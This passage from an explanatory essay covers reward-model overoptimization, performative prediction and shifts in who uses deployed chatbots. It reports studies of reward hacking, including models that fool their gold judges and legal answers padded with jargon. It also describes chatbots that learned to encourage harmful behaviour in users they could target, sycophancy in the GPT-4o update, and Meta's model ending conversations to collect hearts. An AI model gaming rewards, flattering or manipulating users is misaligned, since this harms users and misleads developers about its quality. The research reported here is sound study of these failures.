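Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, had heavy tails, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model would score extremely highly. Using the best string in 1% of responses would have taken a KL divergence of about 13, more than choosing the best of 60,000 responses takes, and would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse errors, but catastrophic Goodhart doesn't seem to be the main danger for these two models.

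### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods don't use a separate reward model, so there is no separate score to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same rise and fall in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point. Their gold standard was GPT-4's judgement of whether each summary was better than one from the dataset.

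Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, and their best-of-n formula did about as well. Models with weak restraints often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest models overoptimized soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the methods. Size mattered more than it did for Gao and colleagues, possibly because the same network serves as both the language model and the reward model.

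This happens because comparisons give no information about responses that aren't in them. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The data contain two comparisons between the first and second responses, and each wins once. Under DPO, a model that gives each of those two responses half the time fits the data well, but a model that always gives the third response, which nobody has judged, fits them equally well. In a small simulated task, all three training methods shifted probability onto responses absent from the data.

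### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one by separating two budgets: K, the KL divergence that the developer allows, and M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their model, the gold scores of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They proved that no method can raise the average gold score by more than

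σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K applies even with unlimited data, because a model that stays close to its starting point can't favour good responses by much. The limit from M holds however far the developer lets the model move. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the quality of the rest. No one can do better than pick the best of those 2pM responses, and the best of m normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues showed that a suitable dataset and proxy can achieve gains of this order.

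They recommend a K of roughly log(pM), because moving further would gain little. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the recommended KL budget by log 10, or about 2.3, whatever the size of the original dataset.

The theory explains why the gold score stops rising but not why it then falls. Its ideal proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the data, so optimizing harder against that proxy can't lower the expected gold score. In practice the gold score can fall because a trained proxy is worse than this ideal, especially on responses unlike those in its training data.

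Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. A curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Gains grew slowly, since √(log M) rises by only 40% when the data increase 500-fold. The exact formula is less certain, because for the smallest proxy a curve based on log M fitted almost as well with noise-free labels and slightly better with noisy ones.

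Each prompt in this experiment contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore come from covering a wider range of prompts. The researchers selected or reweighted responses that a language model had already written. They left training the model and testing with human judges for later work.

### Human ratings and newer judges

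Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, as ideal optimization with a KL penalty would, and calculated how the average human rating changed. For small KL divergences, the gain is approximately

A√KL + B × KL.

This is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with different symbols, but Choi and colleagues derived it mathematically instead of choosing it for its fit. B is usually expected to be negative when gains level off. A is √2 times the covariance between the proxy and the human rating, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy. The initial gain therefore depends on the same correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues require of a proxy, while B reflects how that relation changes as higher-scoring items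 gain weight.

Estimates of A and B from 30% of the items predicted the gains on the other 70% better than estimates of A alone. But these tests stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10, and even choosing the better of two responses produces a divergence of 0.19. The tests therefore support the formula for the first part of the rise but can't confirm the fall. When the researchers trained a language model with DPO, the gain, as measured by a reward model rather than by people, was only about half what the idealized calculation implied.

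Developers now often have a language model judge answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Researchers can measure overoptimization with a stronger judge from a different family of models, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does after every 20 steps of training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured it with a panel of three leading models, and found that training with a stronger judge greatly reduced exploitation of the judge's mistakes but did not eliminate it.

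*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that on medical questions with a weak training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left out some of what makes an answer good.

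The gold judge can fail too. In *Checking the Checkers*, models trained against judges that reason before they score learned to write responses that also fooled the gold judge, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. The gold score keeps rising in that situation, so a researcher who relied on it would miss the problem.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reward hacking was less frequent with larger models and better-designed rewards, but the lowest rate, in a 32-billion-parameter model, was still 11.9%.

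A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a model is safe from overoptimization. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% accuracy between steps 15 and 45, while its proxy reward rose and its KL divergence stayed below 0.01. That test had only 84 questions, but on a larger set of 320, accuracy was 43 percentage points lower after the full training than before it. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, targeted change to a model could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little to the KL divergence.

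## How a deployed model changes who uses it and for what

Gao and colleagues had no users, so they could hold the judge and the prompts fixed. A company with a deployed chatbot can't, because its choice of model policy leads some people to leave, others to arrive, and those who remain to bring different requests. When the company refits its reward model to its current users' feedback, a bad policy can look better each time the company checks it.

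### When dissatisfied users leave

In the earlier example, the gap between the technical answer, A, and the plain one, B, is +1 for experts and −3 for beginners. At an expert share of 70%, the pooled reward model narrowly favours A, so the company trains its assistant to give A. Suppose that 95% of experts and 80% of beginners stay in each round and nobody new arrives.

| Round | Users left of 1,000 | Experts' share | Pooled score gap | Average of individual gaps |
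|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 70.0% | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 905 | 73.5% | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 824 | 76.7% | 0.29 | +0.07 |
| 10 | 451 | 92.9% | 0.76 | +0.71 |

If the gaps measure how much people benefit, A was the wrong choice at the start, because the average was −0.20. After two rounds, the average among the remaining users is positive, and the refitted reward model favours A almost three times as strongly. Neither the users' preferences nor the answers have changed, so the average over all 1,000 original users is still −0.20, but 108 beginners and 68 experts have left and no longer give feedback.

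New users slow the drift but don't stop it. If 70 experts and 30 beginners join each round, and 5% of experts and 20% of beginners leave, the numbers settle when departures equal arrivals, at 70/0.05 = 1,400 experts and 30/0.20 = 150 beginners. Experts then make up 90% of users, although they are only 70% of the people who try the assistant, and the pooled gap is 0.69.

This can also happen when people keep using the model but stop asking it certain kinds of questions. If a beginner gives up on technical questions but still asks for recipes, the company no longer learns which technical answers that person would have liked. The effect on the comparison between A and B is the same as if the beginner had left.

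The drift can also lead the company to reverse the model policy that started it, because people join and leave for many reasons besides the kind of answer they get. Suppose the new assistant gives technical answers but is also much better at reading photographs of homework, and 200 beginners join the original 1,000 users for that reason. Experts fall to 58% of users and the pooled gap becomes −0.22. The refitted reward model now scores B higher, so a company that follows it will reverse its choice after one round. This corrects the original mistake by the standard of average benefit, but only because the homework feature happened to attract the people whom the company had served badly.

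Retention can also differ from how much users like a model for other reasons. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models users who stay with a speaker-verification service if it recognizes them correctly, and loan applicants who stay if they are approved. A lender could therefore keep customers by approving loans that they can't repay.

### Stable and optimal models

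When using a model changes the data on which people later judge it, researchers call the feedback *performative prediction*. A site that predicts you will like a video shows it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there, and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the field, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020.

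The idea is older in economics. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds continuously to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) rejects the view that the modern theory just restates Goodhart's law. The traffic example suggests why, since the forecast changes the traffic even if nobody uses it as a target.

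Write D(θ) for the data that appear after a company deploys a model with parameters θ, and Risk(θ, D) for that model's average loss on data D. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data it has brought about:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would bring about:

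Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′.

A company can check whether a model is stable with the data it has, but to check whether the model is optimal, it would have to know how people would respond to models it has never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model generates give no reason to doubt it.

In the example with new arrivals, let the loss be the chance that a user would have preferred the other answer. An assistant that gives A ends up with 90% experts and a loss of 34%. If giving B reverses the retention rates, so that 80% of experts and 95% of beginners stay, the company ends up with 350 experts, 600 beginners and a loss of 30%. Both choices are stable, because the refitted reward model scores the answer the assistant already gives higher than the alternative. B is performatively optimal by a small margin, but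 it leaves the company with 950 users instead of 1,550. Performative optimality counts only the loss among remaining users, so driving away dissatisfied users can lower that loss.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of reducing the loss. A company that has been using model φ and switches to θ gets

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures how well the new model suits current conditions, and improving it is what people normally mean by learning. The term in brackets is the effect of changing the data, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. When the assistant first gives A to a population with 70% experts, the loss is 47%. The loss later falls to 34% with the same answers, so the whole improvement comes from steering, even if the company never intended it.

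Perdomo and colleagues also found a condition under which repeated retraining settles down. Let ε measure how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, β how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is one half, three rounds leave at most one-eighth of the original distance. The theorem doesn't cover the example of the experts and beginners, because the assistant there jumps between always giving A and always giving B. That example can therefore have two stable outcomes, and the company's first choice can determine which one it reaches.

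*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the same framework to language-model systems that influence which prompts and responses enter their own training data. It also raises the problem that an estimation error in one round affects the data for the next, so uncertainty carries over from one round to the next. Ordinary margins of error leave this out because they take the data source as fixed.

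### Fewer beginners, or beginners with new tastes

The pooled gap could also have risen from 0.10 to 0.29 if everybody stayed but beginners got used to technical answers, moving their gap from −3 to −1.39. With experts still at 70%, the pooled gap is again 0.29, but in this case the average over the original 1,000 people really has risen, from −0.20 to +0.28. Whether that is good depends on whether beginners learned to understand technical answers or merely stopped expecting plain ones.

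*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews terms for two kinds of shift. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In a *concept shift*, that relation changes. The paper also describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which decisions based on a model change the relative sizes of groups in its later training data, and some groups may eventually disappear from the data.

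If the developer recorded which users were experts, the departure of the beginners would count as a covariate shift. When votes are anonymous, it looks like a concept shift, because A's win rate for the same prompt and the same two answers rises from 52.6% to 57.2% even though nobody's tastes have changed. The developer could distinguish a change in who votes from a change in tastes by showing the same people the same answers again, as long as it also asked those who have left.

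### How a minority shrinks

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied retention in a single service that retrains on its users' data. If group k has λ users at time t, the expected number in the next round is

λ(t+1) = λ(t) × ν(R) + b,

where R is the group's average loss, ν(R) the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and b the number of new arrivals. People in the model leave more often when the service works badly for them, and what each group needs never changes.

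In one example, a model outputs a single number for everybody. One group wants −1, the other wants 1, and each person's loss is the squared distance from what they want. If the groups are equal in size, the best choice is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the fraction of people who stay at loss R is ν(R) = exp(−R), 37% of each group stay. This looks like a fair and lasting compromise.

But suppose the groups start with equal numbers and equal service, and one then becomes slightly larger by chance. The best number moves towards that group, its loss falls, and more of its members stay. For small imbalances, each round multiplies the difference between the groups by 3/e, or about 1.10. Eventually the model gives the larger group almost exactly what it wants and keeps nearly all of its members, while only about 2% of the other group stay each round.

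Balance can be more stable than this. If retention fell faster with loss, so that ν(R) = exp(−1.5R), only 22% of users at the midpoint would stay each round. Most users would then be new arrivals, and an imbalance would shrink by about 11% a round. Hashimoto and colleagues derived a general condition for stability, which depends on how much helping one group hurts the others and how strongly users' departures respond to their losses.

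They also simulated a classifier serving two groups, with 1,000 new users from each group in every round. One boundary worked well for both groups at the start. Random fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, and retraining favoured the larger group. In most runs, the classifier's accuracy on the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10% to 90%. They asked 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to copy out tweets in that dialect or in Standard American English using one of the systems. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. In a simulation based on these answers, about 70% of the African-American English group stayed under standard training, compared with 85% under a method that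 protects badly served users.

The answers are evidence that the training mix affects people's willingness to stay. The rest of the loop was simulated, because a full experiment with repeated retraining would have cost too much. The workers also copied tweets in a dialect the researchers assigned, and people who write in that dialect every day might react more strongly.

### When users can go elsewhere

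In the examples so far, a person who leaves has no alternative. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, analysed several services competing for the same groups of people. Each group spends more of its time on services with lower error for that group, while each service adjusts its model to reduce error on its current users. They proved that every asymptotically stable outcome (one the system returns to after a small disturbance) is segmented, with each group using a single service.

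Segmentation can solve the problem created by pooling. If one assistant gives A and another gives B, experts will go to one and beginners to the other. Each company will then fit a reward model to people who agree, and both groups will get the kind of answer they prefer. Dean and colleagues argue that more services lead to better outcomes for users, in contrast to the single-service case Hashimoto and colleagues studied. They also apply the idea to tasks. If one language model is better at creative writing and another at homework, each may attract more of the prompts it already handles well.

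In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) found a drawback of this specialization, which they call the overspecialization trap. In their model, each person uses a habitual service with probability τ and otherwise picks the service with the lowest error for them. A service learns only from the people who choose it. As it improves for them, it can become worse for everyone else, which makes it even less likely to get the data it would need to improve for those other people.

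When τ is at least one half, a service provably can end up with an arbitrarily large average error on the whole population, even though a single model with a small error for everyone exists. The proof constructs markets where this happens but doesn't show how common they are. In experiments with film ratings, census records and product reviews, services got stuck in similar ways, including at lower values of τ, but the researchers simulated how people chose between services.

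Dean and colleagues measure how well people do with the services they choose, whereas Narang and colleagues measure how well each service would do for everybody. A company that never plans to serve beginners may not mind doing badly on the second measure, unless its rival closes and the beginners arrive. Its reward model would then be scoring answers for people whose preferences it wasn't trained on. In both studies each person's needs stay fixed, so a service's data change only because its mix of users changes.

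### Learning from users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested parts of this loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, some users rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage the harmful behaviour in them, while still giving appropriate advice to everyone else.

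The researchers set the shares of users in advance and nobody could leave, so the chatbot did not change the mix of users. Its behaviour changed because a conversation reveals something about the person writing. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same answer, the 98% would easily outweigh the 2%. Once it can tell the two groups apart, the small group can determine how the chatbot treats its members without affecting anyone else. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

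Another of their settings comes closer to changing the users themselves. A simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the advice, and gave feedback later in the conversation. The researchers made the harmful action feel good in the short term, so users who took it gave better ratings, and the chatbot learned to encourage it by leaving out its drawbacks. The same user would therefore give different feedback depending on what the chatbot had persuaded them to do. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and they didn't test any of their chatbots on real users.

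Meta tested the effect of such training on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart emoji, which the company calls a Love reaction. They combined this score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, with the Love score weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

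Only about 0.1% of messages received a Love reaction, and these tended to be in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. The people and requests in the positive feedback therefore already differ from those in ordinary use. If companionship made up 10% of messages but received Love reactions at five times the rate of everything else, it would supply 36% of the positive examples, even before the model attracted or drove away any users.

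Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The rate of Love reactions was 9.7% higher with the moderate weight and 28% higher with the larger one, so a rate of 0.1% would become about 0.128%. The biggest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The model also learned to end conversations unnecessarily, because farewells often receive Love reactions. With the larger weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the helpfulness score fell.

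Random assignment shows that the model policy caused the extra reactions, but not that it changed who used the chatbot or for what. The overall rate could rise because people reacted more warmly within each kind of conversation, or because they had more of the conversations that attract hearts. The increases within particular uses support the first explanation, but the published results don't rule out the second. The experiment also didn't include refitting the reward model on reactions to the new versions, which would complete the feedback loop.

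Some of Meta's other results suggest that shifts in composition were small over short periods. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in Love reactions among real users. If each version had quickly attracted a very different mix of requests, fixed prompts would probably have predicted those reactions less well. The correlation could still be high if a shift affected all ten versions alike. The researchers warn that slower outcomes, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict.

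In a separate analysis of retention, a heart ratio 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is still only a correlation, even after adjusting for first-day activity. People who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, though each change had looked beneficial on its own.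 In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new model and liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' results. The blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a New York Times report in which four employees recalled that users of one test version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back every day.

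If the employees' account is right, A/B testing showed that a more agreeable model policy made people return more often, because companies give different versions to different users in such tests and compare the results. That is evidence for the first part of the loop. But the account doesn't include figures or show whether some kinds of user responded more strongly than others. If everybody became equally more likely to return, the mix of users would stay the same.

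OpenAI also reported that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year before. The April update can't have caused a trend that was already under way. Earlier versions may have encouraged it by being pleasant to confide in, but greater familiarity with chatbots would produce the same trend. The case shows how a reward signal from users can push a model policy in a bad direction, but it is only suggestive evidence that the policy then changed the mix of users or requests.

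### A year of change at ChatGPT

The best figures on who uses a deployed model and for what come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). The researchers, several of them at OpenAI, used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations without anyone reading the messages. OpenAI says the sample contained 1.5 million conversations.

*Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* recounts the study's finding that about four-fifths of active users in the first few months had typically masculine first names. By June 2025, fewer than half did. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. This 20-point rise is three times the size of the shift in the experts' share after two rounds of the example, so it could matter to a pooled reward model if people want different things from an assistant at work and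 at home.

New users account for only part of the change. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages occurred within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. Many existing users may have found new uses for ChatGPT. But a group's share of non-work messages would also rise if members who used ChatGPT mainly for work stopped using it, even if the remaining members asked for nothing new.

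The number of work messages more than tripled over the year, so people did not generally stop using the model for work. But some kinds of work shrank as a share of messages, with technical help falling from nearly 12% to 5%. This drop would fit the segmentation that Dean and colleagues predict if programmers were moving to specialized coding assistants, but it could also reflect an influx of people who don't write code.

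During that year OpenAI changed its models several times and added image generation, while chatbots became more familiar to the public. Chatterji and colleagues had no comparison year in which ChatGPT behaved differently, so their results are consistent with the model policy changing the mix but can't show how much of the change it caused. The study also covers only consumer plans, so an employee who moves from a personal account to an employer's disappears from the data. This makes work use look less common, even if they ask ChatGPT the same questions as before.

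## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A deployed assistant may serve its users less well than its reward model predicted. Either the reward model was wrong about the original users, or the mix of users has changed. The published figures on ChatGPT can't separate these causes, but a small example can show how much each one contributes.

### Splitting the shortfall

Let μ₀ be the population of users before a change in model policy and μ₁ the population afterwards. Write W(μ, π) for the average utility of population μ under model policy π, and V(π) for the value that the fitted score predicts, on the same scale. For a new model policy π₁,

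V(π₁) − W(μ₁, π₁) = [V(π₁) − W(μ₀, π₁)] + [W(μ₀, π₁) − W(μ₁, π₁)].

The left side is the total shortfall. The first bracket is the *fixed-population error*, the error the prediction would have had even if nobody had joined or left. The second is the *composition loss*, the fall in average utility caused by the change in population. The equation always holds because W(μ₀, π₁) cancels out. The equation also applies to government policy if π stands for taxes and transfers.

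In the example of the experts and beginners, let π₁ always give the technical answer, A, and measure utility by how much higher each person scores A than the plain answer, B. This gap is +1 for experts and −3 for beginners. When experts make up 70% of users, the pooled reward model predicts a value of 0.10, but the true average is −0.20, so the fixed-population error is 0.30. If the experts' share then falls to 60%, the average falls to −0.60 and the composition loss is 0.40. The whole shortfall is

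0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70.

A composition loss can occur without anyone being worse off. The experts' share of 1,000 users would fall from 70% to 60% if about 167 beginners joined, but the original users would get exactly what they had before. The share would also fall to 60% if 250 experts left. The composition loss is 0.40 in both cases, although the first might be a commercial success and the second a failure.

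The composition loss can also be negative. In the retention example, dissatisfied beginners leave, and after two rounds the remaining users average +0.07. The composition loss is then −0.27, which almost cancels the error of 0.30. A developer who checked only whether current users were as satisfied as predicted would find a shortfall of 0.03 and see little reason to worry.

Overoptimization is the part of the fixed-population error that grows with optimization. Suppose the starting model gives A half the time. The predicted value is 0.05, the true average is −0.10 and the error is 0.15. Training the model to give A every time raises the prediction to 0.10, lowers the true average to −0.20 and raises the error to 0.30, half of which was there before training. In general, true utility falls whenever this error grows faster than the predicted value. Here the error comes from pooling people who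 disagree, whereas in the fixed-judge experiments it came from unfamiliar responses.

If people's own preferences change, the equation needs a third term. Write u₀ for their utilities before the change and u₁ for their utilities afterwards. The extra term is

W(μ₁, π₁; u₀) − W(μ₁, π₁; u₁),

and the other terms use u₀. If beginners get used to technical answers and their gap shrinks from −3 to −1.39, the average at an expert share of 60% rises from −0.60 to +0.04. The extra term is −0.64, which reduces the shortfall from 0.70 to 0.06.

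A developer may not deserve credit for this improvement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that once a model of alignment allows for preferences that change, the goal is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. One possible standard is how people's preferences would have developed without the AI system. *Constructive Alignment* considers this suitable for limiting manipulation, but insufficient when people were already heading towards something harmful, such as addiction. Developers of personalized assistants usually avoid the question by targeting whatever a user seems to want now, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes this approach for failing to allow for changes in the user or in society.

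### What the two cases have in common

The table matches the parts of the tax simulations with those of a reward model.

| | Taxes | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | Tax rates and transfers (a government policy) | Probabilities of responses (a model policy) |
| Population, μ | Households with different wealth and productivity | Users and their requests |
| Data | National totals | Anonymous comparisons |
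| Fitted parameters | One household's tastes | One imaginary judge's scores |
| Prediction, V | The fitted household's welfare | The average score |
| Standard, W | Average welfare of all households | Average utility of all users |
| How π changes μ | It changes who works and what they own | It changes who stays and what they ask |

In both cases, someone fits a wrong model to data from one regime and uses its pseudo-true values to choose another.

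*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts reward models, which depend on the mix of responses in their data, with preference models, which predict which of two responses people will choose. A flexible enough preference model can learn each pair separately. In the earlier example with three responses, it would learn that A beats B 60% of the time, no matter how often C appeared. But its predictions would still depend on who was judging.

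Another similarity is that a model can fit the data well and still give bad results when it is used to guide decisions, as Lucas argued about forecasting models. Han and colleagues saw something similar at Meta, where a chatbot trained with a reward model that predicted users' reactions well still learned to say goodbye too often.

Modern neural networks are much more flexible than the equations Lucas criticized, and might learn how behaviour changes with policy. arpitrage and Imas tested this in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on data from a simulated economy, then used it to predict the economy under settings that weren't in the training data. Its forecasts were close, with about a tenth of the squared error of a simple linear model.

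The transformer did less well when arpitrage and Imas traced the effects of a single shock, such as an unexpected move by the central bank. It usually got the initial direction and rough size right, but its predictions swung back and forth too much and sometimes had the wrong sign. They concluded that the Lucas critique still applies, but with less force than in the 1970s. The test was also easier than a developer's problem, because the transformer received the new settings as an input, while an ordinary reward model has no input that describes the model policy or the mix of users.

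### Failure without a population

A strong reason to doubt the comparison is that overoptimization can happen without a population. There was none in the fixed-judge experiments or in the small artificial environments that Karwowski and colleagues studied. They give a geometric explanation of how true reward can decline.

Suppose a response contains x units of useful detail and y units of padding. A unit of detail takes up twice as much space as a unit of padding, and space is limited, so 2x + y can't exceed 4. Readers value only detail, so the true reward is x, but the proxy reward is x + y. Starting from an empty response, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add detail and padding in equal amounts. The true reward rises too, until the space runs out at x = y = 4/3. From then on, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace each unit of detail with two units of padding. Replacing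 all the detail raises the proxy reward from 2.67 to 4 and lowers the true reward from 1.33 to 0.

Karwowski and colleagues' environments have many more dimensions, but the principle is the same. If the proxy and the true reward point in broadly similar directions, they usually rise together at first. Once optimization reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to move along that limit, and the direction that raises the proxy may lower the true reward, even if the judge and the proxy stay the same.

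Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish failures caused by picking the highest-scoring options from failures caused by the optimizer's actions changing the world. The first kind can favour lucky errors, or lead to extreme cases where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Their example of the second kind is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. Even if the model is accurate, enough windmills in one place will slow the wind. Standard overoptimization is closer to picking extreme cases, while a composition loss is closer to the windmill example.

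### Searching for errors

People in Lucas's argument respond to a government's rule because it affects their own plans. They have no reason to make the economist's prediction too high rather than too low, and Lucas expected most of them to adapt slowly. By contrast, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that optimization against a reward model can systematically favour responses the model overvalues, which amplifies its errors instead of averaging them out. The paper's analysis draws prompts from a fixed distribution, so this amplification doesn't depend on any change in what people ask.

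A government that picks the highest-scoring reform also favours overestimates, but it compares far fewer options. Suppose all the options are equally good and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors. The best-looking of five options will be overestimated by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. With 60,000 options, as in the largest best-of-n test by Gao and colleagues, the average overestimate is about 4.3 standard deviations. That is less than four times as large, with 12,000 times as many options, so in this simple case the two fields differ only in degree.

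More importantly, the calculation ignores that the five reforms in the tax simulations stayed within the range of past American policy, whereas training can produce responses unlike any in the comparisons. The reward model's errors on such responses may be much larger than on familiar ones, and they needn't be independent or normally distributed. Chang and colleagues' results are therefore a poor guide to how badly strong optimization can go wrong.

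### Refitting and experimenting

Developers can collect new comparisons and refit a reward model much faster than a government can replace its tax system. In the example where the experts' share falls to 60%, the refitted pooled gap is −0.17, so the developer would switch to plain answers, the right choice by average utility. The old composition loss disappears because μ₁ is now the starting population. But the true average is −0.60, so the fixed-population error for A rises from 0.30 to 0.43, and the predicted value is no more accurate than before.

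Economists were already refitting their models often when Lucas wrote. If an equation had recently predicted too much, forecasters would lower its constant term by the average error. Lucas credited this practice with making the Wharton model's actual forecasts better than those from its published equations. He compared it to tracking a parameter that takes a small random step each quarter. If each step has variance s², the variance of the parameter's total change is s² after one quarter and 40s² after 40 quarters. Frequent refitting can therefore keep short-term forecasts accurate while leaving a long-term comparison of government policies almost worthless.

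Lucas's point applies to a developer who wants to know how users would respond to an untried model policy. A refitted reward model describes the users that the current model has kept. In the retention example, each refit makes the original mistake look better. Developers can give different versions to randomly chosen users, as Meta did, which is an advantage economists seldom have. Such tests can measure a composition loss directly if they last long enough for people to leave or change what they ask, and the developer tracks those who leave.

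Refitting can also go wrong if it mixes data from different model policies. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy problem in which a dog must decide whether to wear a coat. A barometer helps predict the weather, but the dog can press a button that sets the reading to high without affecting the weather. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, learned in all ten training runs to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat. A2C, another standard algorithm, learned in all ten runs to wait for a genuine high reading, and earned about twice as much reward.

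Ashton suggests that DQN failed because it learned from a store of past experience that didn't record whether the dog had pressed the button. A2C learned only from what happened under its current policy. The problem is simple and involves no human judges, but it illustrates a risk for developers who pool feedback on several versions of an assistant without recording which version each piece of feedback was about.

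### When there is no agreed standard

The split into 0.30 and 0.40 depends on measuring success by average utility. A developer might instead measure the share of comparisons that the assistant's answers win. With 70% experts, the pooled reward model correctly predicts that A will win 52.6% of its comparisons with B, so the fixed-population error is zero. When the experts' share falls to 60%, A wins only 45.8%, so the whole shortfall of 6.8 percentage points is composition loss. By this measure, A was the right choice until the mix of users changed.

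This difference between reward models and economic policy is smaller than it might seem. The households in the tax simulations all had the same tastes, so their average welfare is relatively easy to defend as a standard. A real government also has to decide how to weigh the interests of people who want different things. In both fields, someone has to choose W before the equation can be used to divide a shortfall.

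### Attempts to connect the fields

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), the latter being the Charles Goodhart of Goodhart's law, study a statistician who fits a prediction model to honest data and then publishes it. Future applicants, for example for a loan, can change the characteristics that the model uses, but each change has a cost. They choose the change that maximizes their predicted outcome minus this cost.

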